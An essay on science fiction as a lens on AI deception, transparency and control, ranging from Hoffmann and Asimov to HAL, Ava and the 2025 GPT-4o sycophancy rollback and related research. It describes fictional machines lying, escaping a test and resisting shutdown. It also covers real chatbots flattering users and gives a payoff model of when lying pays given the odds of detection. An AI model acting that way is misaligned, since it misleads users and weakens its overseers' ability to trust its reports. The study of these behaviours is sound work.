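# Science fiction as a means of exploring AI deception, transparency and power

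## Machines in fiction and the terms used here

Science fiction about artificial intelligence (AI) consists of stories, novels, plays and films in which machines think, or seem to, and people have to deal with the results. The idea of thinking machines is far older than the technology. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the oldest known story of this kind is in Homer's *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has golden servants that can think and speak.

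E.T.A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816) deals with a more modern problem, a machine that passes for human. Spalanzani, a professor of physics, introduces a beautiful clockwork doll named Olimpia to the town as his daughter, and a student, Nathanael, falls in love with her. She says almost nothing but "Ah, ah!", but because she never fidgets or looks out of the window while he reads her his poems, he decides that nobody has ever understood him so well. Discovering that she is a doll drives him mad and eventually to suicide. In a comic aftermath, young men begin asking the women they love to sing and dance a little out of time, to be sure they are not courting dolls.

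Later writers keep returning to four questions raised in Hoffmann's story: does the machine tell the truth, can people check, who is in control, and can people and machines live together? Olimpia asserts nothing, but Professor Spalanzani lies about her. The young men try to check with their singing test. Spalanzani is largely in control while the secret lasts. The question of living together arises when Nathanael neglects his fiancée, Clara, for the doll.

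These questions are now practical ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems in daily life. Science fiction and formal analysis offer two very different ways to explore the questions. Science fiction here means fiction that changes some fact of science, technology or society and follows the consequences. This broad definition includes Hoffmann's "The Sandman", which predates the term. Formal analysis means reasoning about AI with explicit models, proofs, probability estimates or controlled experiments. A novelist who wonders whether a machine would lie invents one machine and one situation, while an experimenter can test one machine in many situations, vary how much it stands to gain from lying, and count how often it lies.

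### Deception, transparency and alignment

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief to serve an aim. Lying is narrower. The most widely accepted definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) is that a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to someone else, intending that other person to believe it. A statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it, whereas deception has to succeed. Deception also doesn't require a false statement.

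A deceiver can work in three ways:

- **False statement.** Spalanzani calls the doll his daughter.
- **Misleading truth**, which philosophers call a palter. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but she also went out with him the night before.
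- **Concealment.** Someone knows that a company forced out its chief executive for mismanaging funds, and lets a colleague go on believing the newspaper story about ill health.

Philosophers disagree about whether concealment is deception. If I hide part of the newspaper so that you never learn of a distant earthquake, you have not come to believe anything false, and some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deny that I have deceived you. The definition above is consistent with their view, since under it concealment is deception only when it creates or sustains a false belief.

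The aim is the hardest part of the definition to apply to machines. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that wrongly tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety, and offers three possible explanations. The model may have lacked good information and produced something plausible. It may have had mixed evidence and agreed with what the user seemed to think, because its training rewarded agreement. This is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. Or the model may have had an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, which the false belief served. The user reads the same words in each case, but only the model with its own objective clearly deceives in the strict sense. Sycophancy is a borderline case. Shi and colleagues think most of it is plausibly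 a side effect of training, but they allow that a more capable model might agree with people because it had worked out that agreement earns good ratings.

They themselves prefer a looser definition, which covers any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whatever produced it. This lets researchers measure the harm without first settling whether a machine has beliefs or intentions. But *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that definitions based on effects are too coarse to explain why a model produced a given sentence. A model that repeats a common misconception needs a different repair from one that picks a falsehood because it will mislead. And when a person uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter, the deceptive aim belongs to the person, much as it belonged to Spalanzani and not to the doll. Including the aim in the definition matters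 even more when discussing fiction, because motives make better plots than errors do, and readers used to such plots may see a scheme in an ordinary mistake.

Researchers also give the three routes very unequal attention. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. All 50 test for false statements, nine test for omissions, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. Omission is hard to test because somebody must first decide what the model should have mentioned. So a good score for truthfulness usually means that a model states few falsehoods, which is also true of Mary.

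Transparency is the degree to which people can find out what a system is doing and why. It differs from honesty, because a truthful machine can be impossible to inspect and a lying one could in principle be easy for its owners to inspect. Anyone who opened Olimpia would have found gears. Engineers who open a present-day AI system find a very large set of numbers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of such models as still poorly understood.

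Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what its designers or users want it to aim at. Designers and users may want different things, which complicates this definition. Alignment also does not guarantee honesty, since a system that perfectly serves a dishonest owner will deceive on the owner's behalf.

### How developers make a language model

Language models, which are programs that produce text, are the real systems closest to the talking machines of fiction. Developers build them in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in vast amounts of text. When it gets something wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the model's many simple processing units. These strengths, called weights, are the numbers that engineers find when they look inside the model. The model picks up patterns from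 the text; nobody writes rules of grammar, facts of geography or a code of conduct into the weights.

Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes two methods that developers usually rely on to make the assistant safe. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a curated set of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

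Descriptions of AI, some of them fictional, appear throughout a model's pretraining text. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the model learns from these descriptions how an "AI assistant" will behave, before it is trained to be one. A researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) hoped that more varied stories about AI would feed into the language and data behind real systems.

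### Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics

Fiction's best-known design for a safe machine works quite differently. Isaac Asimov, an American writer who published robot stories from 1940 onwards, gave his robots three built-in rules, which first appeared together in the story "Runaround" in March 1942. In paraphrase:

1. A robot must not hurt a human being, or stand by while one comes to harm.
2. A robot must do what human beings tell it to, unless that would break the First Law.
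3. A robot must keep itself in existence, unless that would break the First or the Second Law.

When the laws conflict, a robot follows the higher-ranked one. A robot ordered to strike someone refuses, because the First Law outranks the Second. A robot ordered to walk into a furnace obeys if nobody's safety is at stake, because obedience outranks survival. A robot on an errand must abandon it when it sees a person drowning. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law" above the other three, which forbids harm to humanity as a whole and so can permit a robot to injure an individual. Many of his plots come from robots following the rules and producing a result that nobody wanted.

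The laws include no rule about honesty or about letting people see how a robot reached a decision. A robot has to tell the truth only when someone orders it to and the truth will do no harm. Asimov thought the laws were obvious because they apply to any tool, which should be safe to use, do its job, and not break in the process. That may explain the omissions, since an ordinary tool such as a hammer has no occasion to lie.

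A language model also has nothing that corresponds to the laws in Asimov's robots. In his later stories, the laws are part of the mathematics of the robot's "positronic" brain, and engineers cannot make a working brain without them. Developers of language models can only train a tendency to behave well, and later training can weaken it. *Beyond Safe Data* cites experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten hostile examples made a model drop its safety restrictions.

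### From *R.U.R.* to *AI 2027*

Between the *Iliad* and the twentieth century, stories of thinking machines appeared and faded along with the craft of making mechanical figures. The modern tradition begins with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and in which manufactured workers rebel and destroy their masters. Asimov, by his own account, was tired of that plot when he started his robot stories in 1940, and he wrote about robots as engineered products with safeguards. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the dangerous machine is HAL 9000, a shipboard computer with a calm voice and almost no body, which kills all but one of the crew. In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer tests a humanoid robot, Ava, who uses him to escape. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, is a scenario, meaning a dated,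 detailed narrative of a possible future, offered as analysis rather than entertainment.

Readers can fairly ask whether the events in *AI 2027* are likely, but that question doesn't matter for *R.U.R.*, a play that loses nothing by being improbable. Improbable stories still shape what people expect, however. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge writes that intelligent machines now "arrive pre-loaded with meaning".

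### Four hopes and four fears

Two researchers at that centre, Cave and Dihal (2019), surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works to work out what the meaning consists of. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* sorts what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The descriptions below follow *Scary Robots*, a later paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal.

| Hope | Fear | How the hope leads to the fear |
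|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI brings much longer, healthier lives | Inhumanity | In extending life, a person loses their identity and becomes more machine than human |
| Ease: machines take over the drudgery | Obsolescence | People free of work turn out to be people without jobs |
| Gratification: AI supplies pleasure and company | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising | The power that people built turns on them |

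Nathanael and Olimpia fit the third row almost perfectly. Cave and Dihal argue that control determines whether a pair tips towards the hope or the fear. The imagined future looks attractive while people control the machine, or believe they do, and turns into the matching fear when they lose control. The hopes are therefore unstable, because whatever would fulfil one of them also makes its matching fear possible. In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal attributes this to the humanlike qualities a machine would need to do what people hope for, which would also leave it free to refuse.

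Some independent evidence supports this. An analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, discussed at the Royal Society workshops, found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. This shows what film-makers care about, but not that control would decide how things turn out in real life.

A survey by Cave and colleagues gives modest support to the idea that the hopes and fears come in pairs. They presented the eight ideas separately, in random order, to a sample of 1,078 members of the British public and asked which they had come across before. Similar shares recognised ease (53%) and obsolescence (55%), gratification (16%) and alienation (20%), and immortality (19%) and inhumanity (13%). Dominance (30%) and uprising (44%) were further apart. However, two ideas can be equally familiar without being connected in anyone's mind, and the wording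 for obsolescence mistakenly included relationships and socialising, which belonged under alienation. The scheme comes from English-language Western stories, and the researchers warn against applying the survey results to other countries.

A further difficulty with control as the deciding factor is that alienation and obsolescence can happen without any loss of it. Dihal's argument about machines that are free to refuse suits the uprising well, and the nearest term in present-day safety research is "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. But Olimpia had no will of her own and never disobeyed anybody, and Nathanael still gave up Clara for her. Similarly, a factory owner may have perfect control over the machines that replace workers, who have no say in the matter.

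## How a story can work as a thought experiment

Olimpia is an odd counterexample to a claim about control because Hoffmann made her up. But scientists and philosophers often test general claims with thought experiments, which are imagined cases set up to test what follows from a premise. Galileo's is among the best known. Aristotle had taught that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If someone ties a light stone to a heavy one, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone would alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. Aristotle's rule therefore gives contradictory answers, which we can discover without a physical experiment.

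Philosophers disagree about how much an argument like this proves. *Introduction* (2014), written for an issue of *Perspectives on Science*, accepts that thought experiments are a normal part of scientific practice but asks whether Galileo's imaginary bodies really refuted Aristotle.

### From premise to judgement

A science fiction story can work in a similar way. The author fixes a premise, keeps the rest of the world unchanged and lets characters act, and the reader judges whether the outcome follows. *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2015) gives the example of Hal Clement's novel *Mission of Gravity* (1954). Its premise is a flattened planet, Mesklin, where gravity is 3 times as strong as on Earth at the equator and 700 times as strong at the poles. Clement keeps the known laws of physics and works out what creatures living there would look like and how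 they would cope. He does not have to show that such a planet exists, and a reader who knows some physics can check his reasoning.

People reason like this in daily life too. Someone who thinks "if I had bought a house five years ago, I could have got a mortgage" changes one past event and works out what would have followed. De Smedt and De Cruz note that everyday what-ifs stay close to reality, and that few people wonder what would have happened if a plane had fallen upwards. Novelists can change even the laws of nature. In Richard Garfinkle's *Celestial Matters* (1996), Aristotle's science is true, and space travellers have to get past the celestial spheres.

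Most discussion of fiction and thought experiments concerns finished stories. Uckelman argues in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology* (2024) that writing a story is also a way of doing philosophy. This is plausible because a writer who has to get characters from one scene to the next soon finds out what the premise allows.

Readers have to trust the author most to hold the rest of the world steady. In *Book Symposium*, an online discussion of the philosopher Gregory Currie's work, García-Carpintero quotes Currie's principle that readers expect a departure from the truth to benefit the narrative. Where they see no benefit, they tend to assume, sometimes wrongly, that the story matches the real world. Pedro Almodóvar's film *All About My Mother* (1999), for example, places a flat in a Barcelona square when the real flat is a long way away, so an unwary viewer could come away with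 a false belief about the city. That mistake is harmless, but an author can also change the facts about a machine without readers noticing.

### A robot caught between two laws

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, go to a disused mining station on Mercury. The banks of cells that protect the station from the sun are failing, and the men need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends Speedy, their only modern robot, to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and radio tracking shows him circling the pool.

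The men ride out on two older robots and find Speedy staggering, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan and inviting them to play games. Powell works out the cause by asking Donovan for the exact words of the order. Donovan had told Speedy that they needed selenium, explained where it was, and told him to get it. He hadn't made the order sound urgent because he thought the errand was routine.

The wording matters because, in this story, the ranking of Asimov's Three Laws depends on strength. Each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain. The Second Law (obey orders) ranks above the Third (protect yourself) because an order normally sets up a stronger potential than danger does. But Donovan's casual order set up a weak one, and Speedy's makers had strengthened the Third Law because the model cost as much as a battleship. Carbon monoxide is seeping out of the ground near the pool, and it corrodes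 iron, Speedy's main material. The danger grows as he approaches, and he stays at the distance where the urge to retreat exactly balances the urge to obey, with half his brain out of order.

Shouting new orders at Speedy does no good in this state, so Donovan suggests increasing the danger. The two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated, onto the hot ground behind him. He backs away, but drifts back to his old path as the gas disperses. "We can only change the position of balance," Powell concludes.

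That leaves the First Law, under which a robot may not let a human being come to harm. Powell walks into the sunlight in a suit that protects him for twenty minutes, and keeps going until he is too far from the shade to get back by himself. His old robot, which is not supposed to move without a rider, comes after him and ignores his order to stop. At the last moment Speedy returns to normal and carries Powell to safety. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and he is back in 42 minutes.

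### The balance as a formula

Asimov gives no equation. The model below is an illustration and is not his. Let *r* be Speedy's distance from the pool. The order pulls him towards the pool with a strength *c*, which is the same at every distance. The danger pushes him away with a strength of *k*/*r*², which rises steeply as he gets closer. The number *k* is larger when there is more gas, or when the makers have given self-preservation more weight. Speedy stops where pull and push are equal:

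*c* = *k*/*r*², and therefore *r* = √(*k*/*c*)

| Situation | *k* | *c* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual order | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| More urgent order | 100 | 25 | 2 |
| Casual order, with extra gas from the acid | 400 | 4 | 10 |

If Speedy strays closer than the balancing distance, the push is stronger than the pull and sends him back out. If he strays further, the pull is stronger and brings him back in. So he returns after any disturbance, which is why the acid fails. It drives him from 5 out to 10, but when the gas clears, *k* falls back to 100 and he returns to 5.

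The formula makes several points clearer than the story does. Only the ratio of *k* to *c* matters, so an expensive robot with an urgent order can stop at the same distance as a cheap robot with a casual one. To halve the distance, Donovan would need an order four times as strong. In this version, no order could bring Speedy all the way to the pool, because the push grows without limit as *r* approaches zero. If the push instead levelled off near the pool at, say, 30, any order stronger than 30 would carry him in. Powell's account suggests that it does level off, since he says that a robot will normally walk into danger if ordered to. But Asimov never tests this, because Donovan's emphatic second order sends Speedy to another pool.

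The formula also doesn't explain why Speedy goes in circles. Pull and push balance at every point on the ring, so he could just as well stand still. To account for the circling, which gives the story a memorable image and its title, Asimov needs a further assumption, perhaps that a robot with an unfinished errand keeps moving.

The story contains much that the formula leaves out. In the story, *c* is low because Donovan thought the job was routine, and *k* is high because a company wanted to protect an expensive product. Each decision was sensible by itself, and the fault appears only when they combine. In the formula, stopping at 2 is no better or worse than stopping at 5, but either distance means death for two men in an overheating station. The rescue depends on the First Law, which is also outside the formula. Powell describes this law as a potential too, but one that nothing can outweigh,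 so it works as an absolute priority. Asimov's robots therefore combine a trade-off between obedience and self-preservation with a fixed rule that human safety comes first.

### Can readers learn about the world from fiction?

Speedy never existed, so the story may not hold a real lesson about conflicting instructions. Philosophers disagree about whether made-up cases can teach people anything about real ones, and much of their disagreement is about the detail in made-up cases.

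The Harvard philosopher Catherine Elgin sees no sharp break between science and art in their use of thought experiments. *Understanding* (Elgin, 1993) describes thought experiments as scientific fictions, and literary fictions as aesthetic thought experiments. Her argument rests on exemplification, in which a sample draws attention to some of its own features and not to others. A paint card shows a colour, for example, and customers know that the card's size is irrelevant to their wall. Because exemplification is selective, Elgin argues, an idealisation can be strictly false and still give insight into what it stands for. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* adds that a model should leave things out, since too much information hides the pattern. On this view, "Runaround" can be false about Mercury, and about every robot ever built, and still display a real pattern, the stable balance between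 a pull and a push.

One objection to Elgin is that a sample is useful only if the target has the same feature. A paint card in a colour that the shop does not stock misleads the customer, however closely they look at it. Elgin could answer that scientific models have the same limitation, and that scientists deal with it by checking a model against its target. That is a fair answer, but someone then has to check the story in the same way, and novelists seldom do.

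De Smedt and De Cruz defend fiction for nearly the opposite reason. They think philosophical thought experiments have too little detail. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Readers usually approve of diverting it, but feel very little. De Smedt and De Cruz compare this with "33", an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2004). The last surviving humans are fleeing through space from an enemy who finds them every 33 minutes. Their leaders suspect that the enemy is tracking one ship, a liner with 1,345 passengers, and they destroy it. The pursuit ends and 47,973 people live. The decision saves more lives for each one lost than diverting the trolley does, but the viewer has come to know the people who make it and sees their guilt afterwards.

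De Smedt and De Cruz's best argument is that some consequences are hard to appreciate without emotional involvement, which stories create and bare scenarios do not. They also argue that fiction covers questions that a formal treatment omits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used probability theory to argue that either we very probably live in a computer simulation or future generations will never run any. Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964) had already depicted simulated people who do not know they are simulated, and it also explores what their creators owe them, a question Bostrom's argument leaves out. De Smedt and De Cruz also cite some experimental support. In one study, people who had read fiction were more comfortable with uncertainty afterwards than people who had read non-fiction of similar length and difficulty.

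However, open-minded and involved readers can still be wrong, and some of the research that De Smedt and De Cruz cite suggests that stories can make readers worse judges of fact. In one experiment, people read stories containing information that the researchers had made up, and later claimed to have known it before reading. Emotional involvement may also be less reliable than it sounds. In another study, readers who became absorbed in a story grew more empathic, but those who did not became less so.

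Currie's *Imagining and Knowing* (2020) makes the sceptical case at length. In his introduction to the *Book Symposium*, Currie accepts that fiction can give people reasonable beliefs and sometimes knowledge, but he says the idea that it has the qualities of a good thought experiment "breaks down under pressure". *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the two. A thought experiment works best when it deals briefly with one precisely described problem, without subplots or rhetoric. An admired novel has many vivid characters and surprising turns, and takes days or weeks to read. Its readers cannot easily separate what bears on the question from what merely moves them, and they may have no way of checking what they read. Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, for example, describes in minute detail how a father and daughter come to an understanding, but readers have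 no way to test whether people behave like that, and the difficult prose takes up attention they might have spent wondering whether they do.

Currie also asks for evidence, since feeling that one has gained an insight does not show that one has. According to Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's (2020) review of *Imagining and Knowing*, Currie sees a double standard in which people have to prove that fiction does harm but usually don't have to prove that it does good.

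His critics have several replies:

- Schellekens, in *Book Symposium*, argues that learning from fiction builds up over years and depends on the reader, so that asking what someone learned from *Anna Karenina* is like asking a friend what she learned in 1998. Currie answers that researchers can measure slow effects. They cannot detect the harm done by one cigarette, but they know something about the harm of smoking one to four a day.
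- Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, thinks that Currie underrates imagination in science, which advances through bold ideas that later ones may overturn. This is true of how scientists find ideas, but they then go on to test them.
- Lamarque, in his review of *Imagining and Knowing*, is sympathetic to Currie's caution but thinks that his definitions stack the odds. Currie holds that a reader does not believe that Othello killed Desdemona, but only imagines it in a belief-like way. This opens a gap between fiction and knowledge before any evidence comes in.

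The participants also sometimes mean different things by "learning." Green (2022), in *Fiction and Epistemic Value*, distinguishes philosophers who think fiction gives knowledge from those who think it gives understanding, and evidence against one view need not count against the other.

Currie's argument from complexity is strong against *The Golden Bowl* but much weaker against "Runaround", which has two men, one fault and a passage in which Powell explains the mechanism step by step. Currie and colleagues themselves provide a good reason to take such stories seriously, because people who want to know how a plan might go wrong have to imagine the failure before it happens. The imagined failure is a possibility to investigate, and treating it as an observation would be the fallacy of fictional evidence.

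### Three tests for a lesson from fiction

Before applying a story's lesson to real machines, a reader can ask whether the outcome follows from the premise or only suits the author, whether real systems share the premise, and whether the outcome would stay the same if the details changed.

Authors can adjust a premise until it gives them the plot they want. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, many robot plots depend on conflicts between modified versions of the laws, and the strengthened Third Law in "Runaround" is one example. Speedy's failure to reach the pool follows from that premise, but his circling does not, and the rescue is doubtful. Powell does not know whether the First Law will still work on a robot in Speedy's condition, and it works because Asimov decides that it does. "33" has a similar weakness, since the pursuit stops once the liner is gone only because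 the writers made it stop. De Smedt and De Cruz add that in the original script the pilots could see people aboard the liner, but the network objected, and the finished episode shows only ambiguous movement behind the portholes. The network therefore helped decide how terrible the choice looks.

A story can also develop logically from a premise that is false in the real world. The film *Fail Safe* (1964) depicts an accidental American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union despite the official safeguards. If it had described the safeguards correctly, viewers would have had grounds for thinking nuclear war more likely than before. But as Currie and colleagues point out, it is widely accepted that the film's route to disaster depends on misdescribing the real procedures. The premise of "Runaround" is false of language models, which have no built-in laws, but it holds for some real robots. In a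 long-established steering method called artificial potential fields, engineers program the robot to move as if its goal attracted it and obstacles repelled it. Such robots can get stuck short of the goal where the two forces cancel out, and they have no First Law to free them unless someone adds one.

Changes of detail matter because they sway even trained philosophers. In a study that De Smedt and De Cruz describe, philosophers considered three ways of sacrificing one person to save five: diverting a trolley with a switch, dropping someone in front of it with a lever, or pushing someone in front of it by hand. Those who read about dropping or pushing before the switch were more likely to judge the cases morally equivalent. De Smedt and De Cruz recommend deliberately adding details to a bare case to see what difference they make.

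If the push is *k*/*r* instead of *k*/*r*², with *k* = 100 and *c* = 4, Speedy stops at 25 instead of 5. If it is *k*/*r*³, he stops at about 2.9. The exact distance therefore isn't meaningful, but he stops short in every version. If the Second Law instead strictly outranks the Third, however casual the order, he walks straight into the gas and may corrode before he gets back. A machine can get stuck if it weighs instructions against its own safety, but if it always puts instructions first, it may destroy itself because of an offhand remark.

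## Why fictional machines lie

In "Runaround", Speedy's laws leave him stuck, but he never misleads anyone. In Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), published a year earlier, the rule against harming people makes a robot lie to almost everyone it meets. Later writers gave their machines other reasons to lie. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* has conflicting instructions, Ava in *Ex Machina* wants to escape from a test, and Ash, the science officer in Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979), has secret orders from the company that owns his ship.

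The remedy for a machine's deception depends on its cause. Clearer instructions might have helped HAL, but they would not stop Ash from lying, because Ash's instructions are already clear and the owner wants the deception.

| Machine | What it wants | What it knows | The false belief | How the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie | To spare people's feelings | What everyone is thinking | A woman believes that a colleague loves her; a man believes that he is about to become director | The colleague says he is getting married, and the director denies that he is leaving |
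| HAL | To complete the mission and, later, to stay switched on | The mission's real purpose | Two astronauts believe they are on an ordinary voyage of exploration | In the film, a recorded briefing plays as the surviving astronaut disconnects HAL |
| Ava | To get out | Her examiner is lonely, and her maker may switch her off | The examiner believes that she wants to be with him | She leaves him locked in |
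| Ash | To bring an alien creature back for the company | The company considers the crew expendable | The crew believe he is a human colleague who wants to get them home | An officer reads the order, and a fight exposes his machinery |

### The robot that could read minds

A manufacturing accident has made Herbie telepathic, and four employees of the company that built him are trying to find out how. One of them, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, is secretly in love with another, Milton Ashe. Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her too, and that a young woman who visited him was only his cousin. He tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director, Alfred Lanning, is leaving and that Bogert will succeed him. Both lies are soon exposed, when Ashe mentions his wedding plans to Calvin and Bogert defies Lanning, who has no intention of leaving.

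Calvin works out that Herbie lies to obey the First Law, which forbids a robot to harm people. A robot that reads minds can see kinds of harm that others miss. Shmoop's study guide *RB-34, aka Herbie* lists them in Asimov's words as "hurt feelings," "deflation of one's ego," and "the blasting of one's hopes." LitCharts' *Herbie Character Analysis* suggests that even Calvin missed the lie because it is hard not to think of robots as human. A simpler explanation is that Herbie told her what she most wanted to hear.

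Calvin uses the First Law to take revenge on Herbie. Lanning and Bogert want to know what made him telepathic, but they also want to solve the problem themselves, and a robot's answer would humiliate them. In the passage quoted in Shmoop's *I, Robot "Liar!" Summary*, Calvin repeatedly tells Herbie that he must answer and that he must not, because either choice would hurt them, until he goes mad. Speedy could at least stay at a distance where two urges balanced. Herbie has no such way out, because speech and silence both break the First Law, which no other law outranks.

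### When a lie pays

Most people suspect a liar of expecting to gain something. A simple model shows when a machine that calculates would lie. Let *G* be the gain from a lie that works, *L* the loss if someone detects it, *q* the chance of detection, and *H* the payoff of honesty. On average the lie is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*, so lying pays when

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* > *H*, or equivalently *q* < (*G* − *H*)/(*G* + *L*)

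The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Situation | *G* | *L* | *H* | Lying pays when *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Heavier penalty | 10 | 90 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Better reward for honesty | 10 | 40 | 6 | 0.08 |
| Honesty costs as much as getting caught | 10 | 40 | −40 | 1 |

Raising the payoff of honesty from 2 to 6 deters lying as much as raising the penalty from 40 to 90. The last row is more worrying because if telling the truth brings the same disaster as getting caught, lying is the better choice unless detection is certain, however heavy the penalty.

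Some lies also have to be maintained over several conversations. Suppose that a machine has a 5% chance of being detected in each one. In the starting case, the lie is still worth the risk over three conversations, when the total chance of detection is about 14%, but not over four, when it is about 19%. Ash and HAL both have to keep a secret from people who live alongside them, which makes their deceptions riskier than a single false answer.

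Herbie does not fit the condition. Calvin was bound to hear about Ashe's wedding, so *q* was close to 1. At *q* = 0.9, the lie in the starting case is worth 1 − 36 = −35, compared with 2 for honesty. Herbie could read Ashe's mind, so he had the information to work this out. A robot that wanted to minimise Calvin's pain over the whole month would have told her the truth. Herbie instead behaves as though *q* were zero, applying the First Law to the hurt he can see but not to the greater hurt to come.

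### Flattery in real chatbots

Training can produce the same short-sightedness in a language model. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what probably happened. During reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's replies on several measures, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score that had been holding sycophancy in check.

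The checks before release did not stop it. The standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a small trial with real users went well, and OpenAI trusted the trial over the testers. The trial users were the people being flattered, so their approval was weak evidence, much like Calvin's faith in Herbie.

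The likeness is structural, since Asimov's engineers and OpenAI both adopted a reasonable rule that depended on a person's immediate reaction to a reply. A thumbs-up usually arrives before the user has acted on the advice, so the score leaves out any later loss. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and said it would give more to long-term satisfaction. In terms of the model, that would put some of *L* back into the calculation.

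It may not put back enough, because people can remain satisfied with a model that flatters them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all 2,000 posters were in the wrong, but the models told 51% of them, on average, that they were not at fault. In another experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), adds a third experiment,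 bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants also rated the two kinds of model as equally objective. The wording of the replies may explain why. One user asked whether they had been wrong to tell their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed when they weren't. The model called this "unconventional" and suggested that it came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. That reply contains no checkable falsehood, so it would pass a test that counts false statements.

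Anthropic's more recent *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports lower figures. It covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's Claude models what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. These figures are not comparable with the 51% above, which came from cases where Reddit users had already voted against the person asking. The grader was itself a Claude model, although staff checked a small share of its verdicts by hand. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems, and the rate in relationship advice halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company cautions that other things also changed between the two versions.

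Unlike these systems, Herbie knows the truth and chooses to say something else. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for a corresponding moment inside three small models. They collected multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly unless the user added a remark such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied the model's internal state from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the right answer.

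In one of the models, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to affect the model at around layer 12. The model did not start retrieving an answer until layer 17, so the opinion biased the search from the start. When the researchers disabled a small set of components that carried the opinion, most of the sycophancy disappeared, and the model answered ordinary questions almost as well as before.

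Other results are closer to Herbie's case. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes sycophancy as overriding learned knowledge in a model's deeper layers. It also found that "I believe" swayed models more than "They believe", while a user's claim to be an expert made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues also found that a separate set of components suppresses the correct answer a model has just given and promotes another when the user merely asks "Are you sure?" That is more like withholding a known truth, though much larger models may work differently.

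Some agreement isn't flattery. A person who is unsure of an answer may reasonably change it when someone confident disagrees, and *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures how models' conformity varies with their uncertainty. To separate flattery from uncertainty, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts only cases in which the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly. Surveys of personal advice can't do this because their questions have no answer key.

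### Ava and the test she has to escape

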